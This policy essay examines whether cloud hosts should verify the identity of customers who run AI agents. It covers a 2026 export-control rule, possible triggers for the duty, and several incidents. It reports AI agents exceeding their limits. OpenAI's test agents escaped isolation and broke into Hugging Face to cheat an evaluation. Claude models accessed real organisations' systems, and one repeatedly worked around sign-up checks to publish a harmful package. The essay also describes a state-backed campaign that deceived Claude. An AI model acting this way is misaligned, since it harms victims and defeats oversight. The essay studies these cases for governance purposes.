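Law firms' summaries of the rule seem to conflict on where it applies. Katten refers to a data centre "anywhere in the world", and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) refers to data centres "in any jurisdiction". Both phrases seem to include data centres in the US. However, Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the control as applying to operators of chips at non-US data centres, as does Greenberg Traurig.

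The narrower description is almost certainly right, because the regulation restricts only exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, even though it includes the phrase "any destination worldwide". National Law Review explains that a chip sold to a data centre in Virginia has not left the United States, so its sale is not an export, re-export or foreign transfer. The note on customer checks refers to the "foreign data center", and the preamble refers to data centres outside the United States. BIS's summary, which mentions "third countries", also fits this reading.

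A company from Shenzhen could therefore rent 1,000 H100s from a host in Virginia without triggering section 744.24, but the host would need a licence to rent the company the same chips in Finland. This is an odd result for a rule meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies. Other US laws, such as sanctions on particular companies, might still prevent the Virginia rental. The unfinished 2024 proposal would have required the Virginia host to identify the customer.

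The Remote Access Security Act might close this gap. Latham & Watkins says the bill would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items in the United States. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Which agents the rule covers

For agents, the main advance on the 2024 proposal is that the host does not have to know whether the customer is training a model. It also does not have to distinguish an agent from a chatbot, which no one has shown that hosts can do reliably. It needs to know how many chips are available to companies from listed countries, and for direct rentals most of that information is on its bills. Because TPP measures what a chip can do, an idle chip counts as much as one in use.

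A large Chinese company that ran its customer service agents on 1,000 rented H100s in Finland would clearly be covered. The travel agency would not, since it rents a machine with no GPU and its owner is not from a listed country. If the Lisbon studio's eight GPUs were H100s, they would total about 127,000 TPP, around 1 percent of the threshold. A studio in Shenzhen with the same eight chips, counted on its own, would also be far below the threshold.

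Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule leaves open whether a data centre must add up the computing power it provides to separate customers from listed countries. The answer determines whether the Shenzhen studio matters. If customers are added together, 95 unrelated small companies from those countries, each renting a server with eight H100s, would put a host over the threshold. The host would then need to know the ownership of every customer that rents even one such server. If BIS counts each customer separately, a host could reasonably concentrate on its few largest accounts. The regulation refers to access for "companies", and the plural slightly favours adding customers together. Katten's summary, however, refers to a single company, and Katten advises tracking computing power for each customer group.

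A cautious host will probably check everyone who rents advanced chips, because it must satisfy its suppliers that it knows of any ownership in a listed country. Katten recommends that data centres screen customers and their beneficial owners, ask what they will use the chips for, prohibit resale to restricted companies and reserve the right to audit. Hosts may therefore ask some operators of small agents identity questions that the rule does not strictly require.

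The November 2026 rule may cover model providers, which the 2024 proposal mostly left out. For example, a Singapore company that rents 2,000 H100s in Finland and sells model access to a company in Shenzhen may be "providing" models to a company from a listed country. Those chips total about 31.7 million TPP, but if the Shenzhen company's agents make 1 percent of the requests, their share is equivalent to only 20 chips. The law firms' accounts do not explain whether the rule counts all the chips or only that share. Agents that use a model through an API share chips almost by design. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that the difficulty is a general one, because customers often share computing resources and workloads move between sites.

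The rule's largest omission follows from its purpose. Section 744.24 doesn't apply to an operator from Portugal, India or the United States, however many agents it runs and for whatever purpose, unless it is acting for a company from a listed country. BIS mentions cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among its reasons for the rule, but a Portuguese criminal running hacking agents on 800 rented H100s would not need a licence.

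### Doubts about BIS's authority

BIS's power over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale doubts that the Act supports the whole rule, because the rule appears to regulate a service that foreign companies provide abroad, and BIS had said for years that providing computing capacity was not an export. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licences for current arrangements would lift. BIS's announcement attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

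BIS can answer that the rule formally controls chips, not services. Export law has long let BIS restrict a sale because of what the buyer will do with the goods, and BIS regulations already treated a change in how someone uses a controlled item abroad as a transfer. An agency may also ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it has.

That argument is strongest when a supplier sells new chips to a data centre that plans to serve a Chinese company, because goods cross a border and the supplier knows why. It is weaker when a foreign operator rents out chips that it bought lawfully years ago. As BIS's earlier advice had emphasised, the operator sends its new customer only the results of calculations, and it is debatable whether renting to that customer is a different "use" of the chip. If a court accepted only BIS's power over sales, suppliers would still have to ask data centres about their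 customers before each new shipment, but a data centre that bought no more chips could stop asking its customers for information.

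## What could trigger an identification duty for agents

A law that requires hosts to identify the customers who run agents must specify when the duty begins. Most proposals for KYC at hosts, including Egan and Heim's from 2023, apply the duty above a certain amount of computing. A computing threshold works much less well for agents than for training.

### A threshold made for training

Egan and Heim mainly wanted to close the rental gap in US export controls and to let the government know who was developing the most capable models. They based their threshold on the total computing a customer uses because hosts can work it out from their bills without looking at the customer's code or data. A host would track the total, with warnings at perhaps 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off any customer who reached the threshold unverified.

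Egan and Heim expected a few frontier developers to use enormous amounts of compute and all other customers to use very little, with hardly anyone in between. The frontier developers can handle the paperwork, and their hosts probably know them already. Heim and Egan (2023) noted in a comment to the Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, that a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the host.

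This reasoning assumes that more computing means more danger. The assumption holds fairly well for training, since more computing typically produces a more capable model. But an agent's operator uses a model that someone else trained, and the damage the agent can do depends on its tools, passwords and instructions. An agent with the administrator's password for a hospital network could shut the network down using only a few thousand tokens. Most of the problem with agents lies in harms like this, which need little computing. Egan and Heim accepted that smaller models could help with cyberattacks or biochemical weapons, but they left such cases to other safeguards because a threshold low enough to include them would burden industry and collect too much information to be useful.

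The amount of computing an operator uses still indicates how far a mistake could spread. If a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, a fault in one probably exists in all of them. A computing threshold could therefore identify the operators with the most copies, though not the ones who intend harm.

A rule for agents would need to use a rate, such as operations per month, or a limit on the chips a customer rents at one time, rather than a running total. A training run ends, but agents can run for years, so any operator would eventually reach a fixed total just by remaining a customer.

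### Who has proposed using hosts

Few researchers have proposed using hosts to oversee deployed agents, and their proposals lack detail. The most relevant is *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024). Many agents run through companies that offer them as a service and can log what they do, but a user who downloads a model and runs an agent on rented machines bypasses those companies. For these cases, the paper suggests that hosts could look for large deployments and ask customers to prove that they have certain measures in place, such as activity logs or an identifier that tells websites they are dealing with an agent.

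That is a duty to show safeguards rather than proof of identity. It also depends on the host being able to recognise agents, which remains unproven. Chan and colleagues call for more research before anyone adopts their measures.

Later work mostly mentions the idea in passing. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) observes that operators with heavy inference needs may have to use the cloud, where KYC rules could apply to them. *Beyond Training* states that the case for using hosts as intermediaries "transfers cleanly to inference", but that nobody has worked out how this would work in practice. Training customers are large and sign up for long jobs, whereas inference arrives as many small requests, often generated by programs. Other recent proposals still concentrate on training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), for example,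 proposes KYC for buyers of computing power as part of a system for stopping large training runs.

There is more interest in having the businesses that deal with an agent check it:

- *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents register before they take economically significant actions, and that businesses verify their credentials much as banks verify customers.
- *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) wants firms to know who stands behind an agent, how much it may spend and how to revoke its authority.
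- Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, and the identity company Tools for Humanity would have websites ask for different degrees of identification. According to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*, they want to avoid making every user disclose an identity.

These schemes suit agents that seek a business's permission to access its systems. An agent that is breaking in won't present a credential, but it may be running on a rented machine, in which case the hosting company has a record of the customer renting it.

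### Three test customers

None of the proposals for hosts settles which customers a host would have to identify. Five triggers seem possible, and three invented customers help show how the triggers differ.

- A student runs one hobby agent that looks for second-hand bicycles and messages the sellers. The harness runs on the cheapest server a host offers and calls a leading model through an API.
- An airline runs 10,000 customer-service agents on rented GPUs, using a mid-sized open-weight model. The agents can rebook passengers and pay refunds of up to $300 without asking an employee.
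- Four intruders rent one server with eight GPUs. They run a strong open-weight model, after removing its training to refuse harmful requests, and use it to break into companies' networks.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that similar intruders attacked it in May 2026. They seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models. They used agents heavily to find weaknesses, for example by trying lists of stolen passwords and scanning newly launched services.

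### Any account

The broadest rule would require hosts to identify everyone who opens an account, whatever they use the machine for. The 2024 proposal took this approach for foreign customers. Egan and Heim also suggested light checks on all accounts, with full checks only for customers above the threshold. Because customers are identified when they open an account, the host doesn't need to detect agents, even when a customer who rented a server for a website in May starts running an agent on it in June.

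All three test customers would have to identify themselves, and so would the florist with a website. Operators who need no new account would avoid the requirement, even if they weren't trying to. The student might move the harness to a laptop to save a few dollars a month. An airline employee might try an agent on a server the company already rents. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) uses the term "shadow AI" for tools that employees use outside approved channels, as in this case. The host would have the airline's name on file but not the employee's.

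The main objection to the rule is that it covers many people who pose no particular risk. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues against most KYC duties for AI and lists conditions that such a duty must meet. These include that a specific class of transactions carries a heightened risk, that milder remedies are inadequate, and that someone can detect precisely who engages in those transactions. Renting a server does not meet the first condition, because it is not a particularly risky class of transaction.

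### Inference capacity or use

A capacity trigger would apply when a customer rents more than a set number of AI chips. The host can check the number rented in its own billing records. The November 2026 rule works roughly this way, with a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100 chips.

The airline would probably fall below that threshold. Suppose each of its agents processes a million tokens a day, a tenth of the heavy agent's load in the earlier calculation, on a model of the same size. Together they need about 10^21 operations a day. An H100 performs about 3 × 10^19 operations a day at 34 percent of full speed and 4 × 10^18 at 5 percent, so the airline needs between 34 and 230 chips, plus spare capacity for busy hours. At that rate, the airline would take about 270 years to reach the 10^26 operations in the 2024 proposal's interim conditions.

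The threshold would have to drop to a single eight-GPU server to cover the intruders. It would then also cover the game studio in Lisbon and, presumably, many university departments. The student would still fall below it because they rented no GPUs.

The airline would also fall outside Heim and Egan's scheme if it bought its model's outputs through an API, because it would then rent only ordinary servers, and the scheme explicitly excludes cloud use without advanced AI chips. A model provider is better placed to apply a threshold on use. *Beyond Training* examined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS, and found that all four count the tokens in each request and can trace requests to an account, although their identity checks fall short of full KYC.

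An operator can drop below a capacity threshold for ordinary reasons. The airline might improve its caching and need fewer chips, split its agents between two hosts so that one failure doesn't stop them all, or let each national subsidiary open its own account. Egan and Heim expected very few customers to be near their training threshold. A threshold for agents would probably have many customers close to it, because companies can run 10 agents, 300 or 9,000, and some customers would cross it whenever business picked up.

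Heim and Egan also wanted the Commerce Department to collect totals from hosts every six months, showing how much computing below the threshold went to each region. These totals could reveal a surge in rentals from one country but would not identify any customers.

### The model served

The duty could instead depend on the model. For example, it could cover anyone who runs an open-weight model that scores above a set level in tests of hacking skill. Such a score measures the danger more directly than a count of chips does. This rule would cover the intruders and leave out the airline, as long as the airline's model scored below that level. The host would have no reason to check the student, because the student's model runs on a model provider's servers, even though that model may be more capable than the intruders'. That omission is tolerable if the model provider knows who its customers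 are.

But a host seldom knows which model a customer runs. It knows if the customer picked the model from the host's own catalogue, but otherwise it can at best estimate the model's size. Hosts may learn less in future, since *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) calls for keeping an agent's sensitive computation private even when the cloud it runs on is compromised. In most cases the host would have to ask customers which model they run, and the intruders would lie about it.

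A test of the model alone also does not measure what an agent can do. *Beyond Training* explains that repeated attempts and longer reasoning can make up for less training. A capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute at run time. Tools and memory in the harness add more capability. The regulator would also have to decide whether a fine-tuned copy counts as the same model, and who tests the copies.

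Operators often choose smaller models just to save money. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, would rather companies use the smallest model that can do the job, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). If the airline had started with a model above the level and then followed this advice, the rule would have stopped applying to it, even though its agents kept the same power over passengers' bookings and money.

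### What the software does

A function trigger would cover software that acts on outside systems without a person approving each step. This is close to what most people mean by an agent, and all three test customers meet the description. But a script that pays the rent each month does too, so the rule would also have to require that a model choose the steps. *How to Count AIs* discusses a lighter version of its registration scheme, limited to high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, and a similar limit on this trigger would exempt the student.

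The host can't see whether anyone approves the steps on an ordinary rented machine, but it can see more on a managed service. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes a preview in which AWS gives each agent a verifiable identity, so a customer can attribute actions to individual agents even when they share an access role. This identifies the agent that acted, but an investigator would still start with the account holder to find out who was behind it. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that oversight gets harder outside AWS because large companies run agents across several clouds and platforms.

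A function rule would therefore depend mostly on customers declaring their agents. The airline's lawyers would make sure it complied, but the student might never hear of the rule, and the intruders would ignore it.

Approval is also often a software setting. The airline might start by having an employee confirm every refund, then turn this off after a month without problems. The rule would then cover the airline, but the customer-service manager who changed the setting probably wouldn't think to tell the cloud host. If an employee instead clicks "approve" 200 times an hour without reading, the airline stays outside the rule, although its agents are in practice unsupervised.

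### Warning signs

Under a behaviour trigger, the host checks a customer more closely only when something looks wrong. Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements includes two such signs: the customer buys much more computing than its stated project needs, or uses it in a way that doesn't fit the stated purpose. For agents, network traffic would be more useful, because a host may be able to see thousands of login attempts or scans of strangers' machines without reading any prompts. Chan and colleagues suggest flagging agents that spend large sums, use a lot of computing or start many other agents. The company running the agent could pause it until the company confirms that the user approved its actions, as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud.

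This trigger would apply to the intruders once they began to attack, but only if the attack was conspicuous. If they tried three passwords a day, the host would probably notice nothing. The host might look for heavy inference instead, since searching code for vulnerabilities can take a great deal of it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) expresses doubt that such use would be unusual enough for a cloud provider to notice.

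Innocent customers can set off the same alarms. Hired security testers also run scans and try passwords, and the Cato Institute thinks regulators would struggle to distinguish risky cyber work from routine work. A bug might make the student's agent send 5,000 messages to bicycle sellers in an hour. After a storm, all of the airline's agents might contact the same payment company at once. These customers could probably explain the activity in a phone call, so a few false alarms would be tolerable.

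The trigger would miss most accidents. If the airline's agents misread a fare rule and refunded the wrong passengers for a week, the host would see the usual connections to the payment company.

### The results side by side

| Trigger | Student | Airline | Intruders | Can the host observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any account | Identified | Identified | Identified, unless their details are false | Yes |
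| Capacity above 12 million TPP | Missed | Probably missed | Missed | Yes, for rented chips |
| Open-weight model above a capability level | Missed | Missed while its model is below the level | Covered, but could lie about the model | Seldom |
| Acts without approval of each step | Covered, but may not know the rule | Covered, and would probably declare | Covered, but would not declare | Mostly on managed services |
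| Warning signs | Only after a fault | Only at unusual peaks | Once a noisy attack begins | Partly |

Only the any-account rule requires the intruders to identify themselves before they attack without asking them what they run. Its drawback is that the student and the florist must identify themselves too. A host could combine it with the behaviour trigger, using a light check at sign-up and a stricter one if the machine starts scanning strangers' networks. This would keep the two levels of checks Egan and Heim suggested, but a customer would move to the stricter level because of their conduct instead of the amount of computing they use.

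A capacity trigger is the easiest to apply, but hosts would learn the least from it about who their customers are. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, the airline would pay between $1.5 million and $10 million a year, and a host generally knows who pays bills of that size. The intruders' server would cost $40 an hour, so they could attack for a whole weekend for less than $2,000, and their bill would look like any other small customer's. Capacity is a better trigger when the government wants to know who owns a large customer, as it does under the November 2026 rule, because a company can pay a $10 million bill in its own name and still conceal who controls it.

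## What knowing the customer adds when an agent causes harm

An identity check costs every customer some time and privacy, so it ought to make a difference when an agent does damage. The case for it has four premises:

- Harmful agents run on machines that someone has rented from a host.
- Victims, hosts and police often don't know who operates them.
- A verified identity would deter operators, help investigators find them, or let a host stop an agent sooner.
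- No other company is better placed than the host to supply that identity.

None of these premises holds for every agent. An agent on a laptop has no host, and the travel agency's agent makes bookings in the agency's own name. First-hand reports of incidents in 2025 and 2026 can be used to test the premises, but the sample is skewed because the reports come from two AI developers and one victim, all of which had detailed logs. When a criminal runs an open-weight model on rented GPUs, no model provider is there to notice the attack and publish a report, yet a host's customer records would matter most in such cases.

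### Four roles for a host

Heim and colleagues describe four roles that hosts could play for regulators: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. They were thinking of the few customers that train or run frontier models on a large scale, but the roles also apply when a small agent causes harm.

| Role | What the host would do about an agent | Does it need a verified identity? |
|---|---|---|
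| Securer | Keep the agent out of other customers' machines | No |
| Record keeper | Preserve logs and account records | Only to name the person responsible |
| Verifier | Check who the operator is, and whether the agent matches what they declared | Yes, for the check on the operator |
| Enforcer | Suspend the machine or the account | No |

Suppose a hospital complains that a rented machine is flooding its appointment system with false bookings. The host can look up which account was using the machine's internet address at the time and shut the machine down, even if the name on the account is fake. Heim and colleagues call such suspensions "highly feasible" because hosts control the hardware and already cut customers off.

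Knowing the customer's identity matters more if the host would rather not cut the customer off immediately. For example, an insurer's agent might have a bug while it is rebooking thousands of patients after a storm, and shutting down its machine could leave those patients with no appointments. A host that knows who the customer is can phone someone who can fix the agent, though an unverified phone number works just as well if the customer is honest. Heim and colleagues also list milder measures, such as turning off only the suspect workload or reducing the computing power available to it.

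After an incident, records can help with what Heim and colleagues call attribution (finding out who is responsible) and forensics (finding out how the fault arose). The customer's identity helps with attribution. Forensics depends on logs, which may disappear when the customer gives up the machine and which an attacker has good reason to delete. A host may therefore help an investigation more by preserving the logs as soon as a complaint arrives than by having checked the customer's passport a year earlier.

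Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, carried out much of its response to a July 2026 intrusion by AI agents without identifying their operator. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it did not know which model had powered the agents, and it named no operator. But it had already closed the openings the agents used, rebuilt the affected machines, begun replacing credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the summary of the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs the agents had left on an outside machine and matched them with its own records. It had obtained the outside logs while fighting off the intrusion, so the investigation depended partly on luck.

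Suspending an account doesn't necessarily stop the agent. Under arrangement A, the operator can start the harness on another host's machine and keep calling the same model provider. Under arrangement B, the operator needs only another copy of the weights and more GPUs. Heim and colleagues say that a host can't currently block a particular model, because the host would have to look at its customers' code or data to find it.

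Even a company that controls both the model and the machines can miss a copy when shutting a model down. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the intrusion. On 29 July they found another version from that family still running and shut it down. A host would be less likely to find every copy of a customer's agent. A verified identity would help the host find the customer's other accounts on its own machines, but not those at other hosts unless the hosts shared customers' names.

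### A malicious operator

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the group, which Anthropic named GTG-1002, as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps. In one typical sequence, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

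Anthropic found the campaign because the activity went on for so long, and it does not credit any identity check. Over the next ten days it traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified victims where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities. As the model provider, it could see the group's instructions to Claude, but not what the group did elsewhere. Anthropic mentions dedicated systems on which the group ran its tools, but not who owned them, so readers can't tell from its report whether the group was a cloud host's customer.

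An identity rule would probably not have deterred this group. People who work for a foreign government have little to fear from a US court, and their employer can supply convincing papers. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that well-resourced customers may try to hide who they are, and suggest hosts might need to commission intelligence reports on them and their owners, as banks sometimes do. A host can do that for a few customers who rent thousands of chips, but hardly for everyone who rents a single server at $40 an hour.

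Verified identities might still have shortened the ten days. If several of the group's accounts had belonged to the same verified person or company, Anthropic could have closed them together once it found one. Anthropic does not say what names were on the accounts, so this advantage is hypothetical. There would also have been no advantage if the group had used a different false identity for each account.

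Identity checks could have exposed the operators' lie to Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were carrying out defensive tests. Claude could not check this from the conversation, but a company that had verified its customer as an employee of a named security firm could have called the firm to ask about the tests. A host would seldom have reason to call, because the claim was in the prompts, which normally only the model provider receives. This supports identity checks at model providers more than at hosts.

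Checks at hosts would be more useful against the four intruders with the rented GPU server. No model provider receives their prompts, and their victims see only an internet address that belongs to the host. If the intruders live where the police can reach them, a true name on the account could lead to an arrest. The prospect of arrest might deter some of them from starting, because they are ordinary people with something to lose. But this is an inference, since none of the incident reports describes an attack that investigators traced through a host's customer records.

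### A careless operator

Most careless operators aren't hiding, so their victims can identify them without the host's help. If the airline's agents refund the wrong passengers, everyone affected knows which airline to call. If the travel agency's agent books 40 seats instead of four, the reservation is in the agency's name and charged to its card.

Strangers who deal with an agent may not know who operates it if it doesn't identify whom it acts for. Suppose the student's bicycle agent gets stuck in a loop and requests the same page of a small online forum until the forum crashes. The forum's owner sees the agent's internet address, looks up which host it belongs to, and sends the host a complaint. The host can forward the complaint to the student, who probably didn't know about the problem and can stop the agent within minutes. The host doesn't need to know the student's name or give it to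 the forum's owner.

If the student ignores the complaint, the host can suspend the machine. A verified identity becomes necessary only if the forum's owner wants compensation. A court could then order the host to disclose the customer's name, and if that name were false, the owner would have nobody to sue. The loss from a crashed forum would hardly justify a lawsuit, but the loss from an agent deleting a small company's order book would. Verifying identity therefore helps only after the harm, and only when the loss is large enough for someone to go to court.

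Some careless customers cause harm by letting other people use their machines. During the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents worked from a machine on Modal, a cloud host. A Modal customer had put a program there that let anyone on the internet run code, Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. Bubna also said that the agents had not compromised Modal's own platform.

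If Hugging Face had asked Modal whose machine this was, Modal would have named a customer who had nothing to do with the attack, even if it had verified that customer's identity perfectly. A working phone number for the customer would still have been valuable, because the customer could have closed the program to outsiders. To find the operator, an investigator would have needed a record of who connected to the program. The 2024 proposal would not have required that record, because its logs covered only customers' own access to their accounts.

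### Known operators who did not notice

OpenAI ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face. It was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. OpenAI reports that agents reached the internet on 8 July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, looking for material to help them solve the tests. In Schneier's extract, Hugging Face describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation.

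No identity rule would have prevented this. OpenAI is among the best-known AI companies in the world, and any cloud host that supplied part of its research environment would have known who its customer was. The agents exceeded what OpenAI had asked them to do, and OpenAI didn't realise in time, although it had several warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
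- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff linked the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call team advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software server. They took the server offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent 91-page analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their analysis is not an independent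 check on how OpenAI handled the warnings in May and June.

Notice was also slow. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents might be responsible until 20 July, a week after the last action in Hugging Face's timeline. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server, and an account at another company that the agents had used for storage.

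The two companies therefore identified the operator by comparing technical records. Customer files would have been a poor substitute, since the agents had used other people's accounts. Besides the machine on Modal, they used the storage account of someone whose login details were already exposed online. That person's verified name would have been misleading. A log of the IP addresses used to access the storage account, like the one in the 2024 proposal, might have helped more.

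Knowing the operator also didn't settle who was legally responsible. On 3 August, after OpenAI had publicly acknowledged its role, the security researcher Schneier asked why the authorities weren't charging the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. If the law doesn't clearly make operators responsible for what their agents do against their wishes, a victim who has the operator's verified name can complain to the operator but may not be able to hold it liable.

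Anthropic's disclosures of July 2026 make the problem of notice even plainer. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that supplied the test environment.

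Identifying the customer can't help until someone notices the harm. The earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, had found all three incidents by the next day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. In one incident, the agents had obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. Two of the organisations replied, and neither had noticed anything, so for roughly three months neither they nor the operator knew there was an incident to investigate.

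A host might have noticed one of the incidents sooner from its network traffic, because the agent scanned roughly 9,000 targets. If the machine was rented, the host could have asked its customer about the scanning, and a company like Anthropic or Irregular would have wanted to know. The host would have needed a reason to look and a way to contact the customer. Both companies were already reachable, so verifying their identities would have added little.

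The third organisation hadn't replied by the time Anthropic published its account on 30 July. If a victim rents its machines, its host can find its contact details in customer records, and could pass on a warning from an operator that doesn't know how to reach it. The usual case for KYC leaves out this use of the records.

### An agent that seeks its own machines

Egan and Heim imagine a worm, an AI model that rents computing power to copy itself. Unlike in the previous cases, there would be no operator to find. An identity check would instead serve to refuse an account to an applicant that no person or company is responsible for.

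RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute published in 2025, offers some evidence that such a barrier can work. It covered the separate abilities an AI model would need to copy itself and keep running, including getting money and computing power. In these tests, models could already rent machines from cloud companies but struggled with identity checks. The institute concluded that the models it tested did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves without human control.

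That finding supports the third premise better than anything in the reports on human attackers, but it concerns models available in early 2025, and later models may pass a check that those failed. The institute also measured what the models could do when given the task, not what they would do unprompted.

One of Anthropic's incidents gives a more recent indication, although the model, Claude Mythos 5, was trying to solve a security exercise, not to copy itself. It needed an account at a public registry of software packages to publish a harmful package, which it took to be part of a simulation. Sign-up requirements delayed it for some time, and several of its attempts to meet them failed. It eventually found a service that did not ask for the information it lacked, and opened the account. Anthropic says the package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the registry's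 security software removed it.

The requirements in that case were much weaker than a passport check. They made mass registration harder but did not establish who the applicant was, so the episode shows little about whether a current model could pass full verification. It does suggest that checks at some providers are of limited use while others offer the same service without them, because the model kept looking until it found a way around them. The episode also shows the limits of acting without an identity, since the registry removed the package quickly without needing to know who had uploaded it, but the code had already run.

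In 2024, the Commerce Department considered letting customers use cloud services before their identities were verified. This would be risky with an agent of this kind, which might need only an hour to copy itself. A host could reduce the risk by limiting unverified customers to machines that are too small to run a capable model or that can't make outgoing connections.

Checks at sign-up also do not prevent misuse of existing accounts. OpenAI's agents ran code on Modal's machines without becoming Modal's customers. An agent seeking computing power could do the same, and its host would have complete and accurate records on the wrong person. To prevent this, hosts need to protect accounts after sign-up, for example by asking for further proof when someone suddenly orders far more machines than usual. This is the securer's role in Heim and colleagues' scheme, and it depends on the customer's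 care as much as the host's.

### Matching the duty to the case

The cases call for different duties.

| Case | What a verified identity adds | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed group | Little, perhaps links between accounts | Monitoring by model providers, warnings between companies |
| Criminal within reach of the police | A name to investigate, and possibly deterrence | Preserved logs, fast suspension |
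| Careless operator | Someone to sue after a serious loss | A contact who can stop the agent |
| Known company whose agent exceeds its instructions | Almost nothing | Monitoring by the operator, prompt notice to victims |
| Agent acting for nobody | A barrier to new accounts | Protection of existing accounts, limits before verification |

Identification is most valuable when a malicious person runs an open-weight model on rented machines and lives where the police can act. All four premises plausibly hold in that case. The operator has a reason to hide, the host is the only company with a business relationship to check, and the police can act on the operator's real name. The case for identification is weaker for agents that use a model provider's API, because the provider also has an account to check and can see what the agent is doing.

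For companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, a duty to give notice would do more. A law could require operators to notify victims within a fixed time of discovering that an agent had entered the victims' systems. Anthropic took three days to do this, so a deadline alone would hardly have changed its case. The greater problem was the months before the discovery. To shorten that delay, operators would have to review what their agents do, at least when the agents have hacking tools. The operator would have this duty because a host normally can't read the agent's logs.

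Hosts could also have duties that don't depend on verified names. When they receive a credible complaint, they could be required to preserve records, forward the complaint to the customer, and suspend the machine if nobody responds. The deadline would have to be short. The 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's timeline average about 160 an hour, and at that pace an agent could take nearly 4,000 more while the host waited 24 hours for a reply.

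A short deadline puts honest customers at risk because they may be asleep when the complaint arrives. The host could ask at sign-up for an emergency contact who can stop the agent, and occasionally check that someone answers. For a small operator this might be a mobile number, and for the airline an operations desk staffed all night. A bank's customer file doesn't usually list such a contact because a bank can hold a suspicious payment until morning, whereas the insurer rebooking patients after the storm would need its machine back within the hour.

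## Evasion, privacy and cost

Identifying customers would help most against criminals who run agents on rented machines, but they have the strongest reason to evade the check. Honest customers would bear most of the expense and most of the loss of privacy. The Cato Institute concludes in a November 2026 essay that KYC rules for AI would "filter for candor, more so than criminality". The essay mainly concerns companies that sell access to models, but much of it also applies to hosts.

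### Getting round the check

A customer can avoid a host's identity check in five main ways, all of which are easier when running an agent than when training a frontier model.

| Way round the check | Frontier training run | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| False or borrowed identity | Hard, because a host negotiates with anyone who spends millions | Easier, because sign-up is automatic and the bill is small |
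| Renting through a reseller | Few resellers have enough chips | Many resellers offer small servers |
| Splitting the work among accounts | Slow, because the chips must constantly exchange results | Easy, because separate agents need little contact |
| Foreign host | Only hosts with very large clusters will do | Almost any host can run a harness |
| Privately owned hardware | Takes a large data centre | A laptop for the harness, a GPU server for a strong open-weight model |

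The model is harder to move than the harness, because using a model through an API still requires an account with its provider, and running a strong open-weight model usually requires several expensive GPUs.

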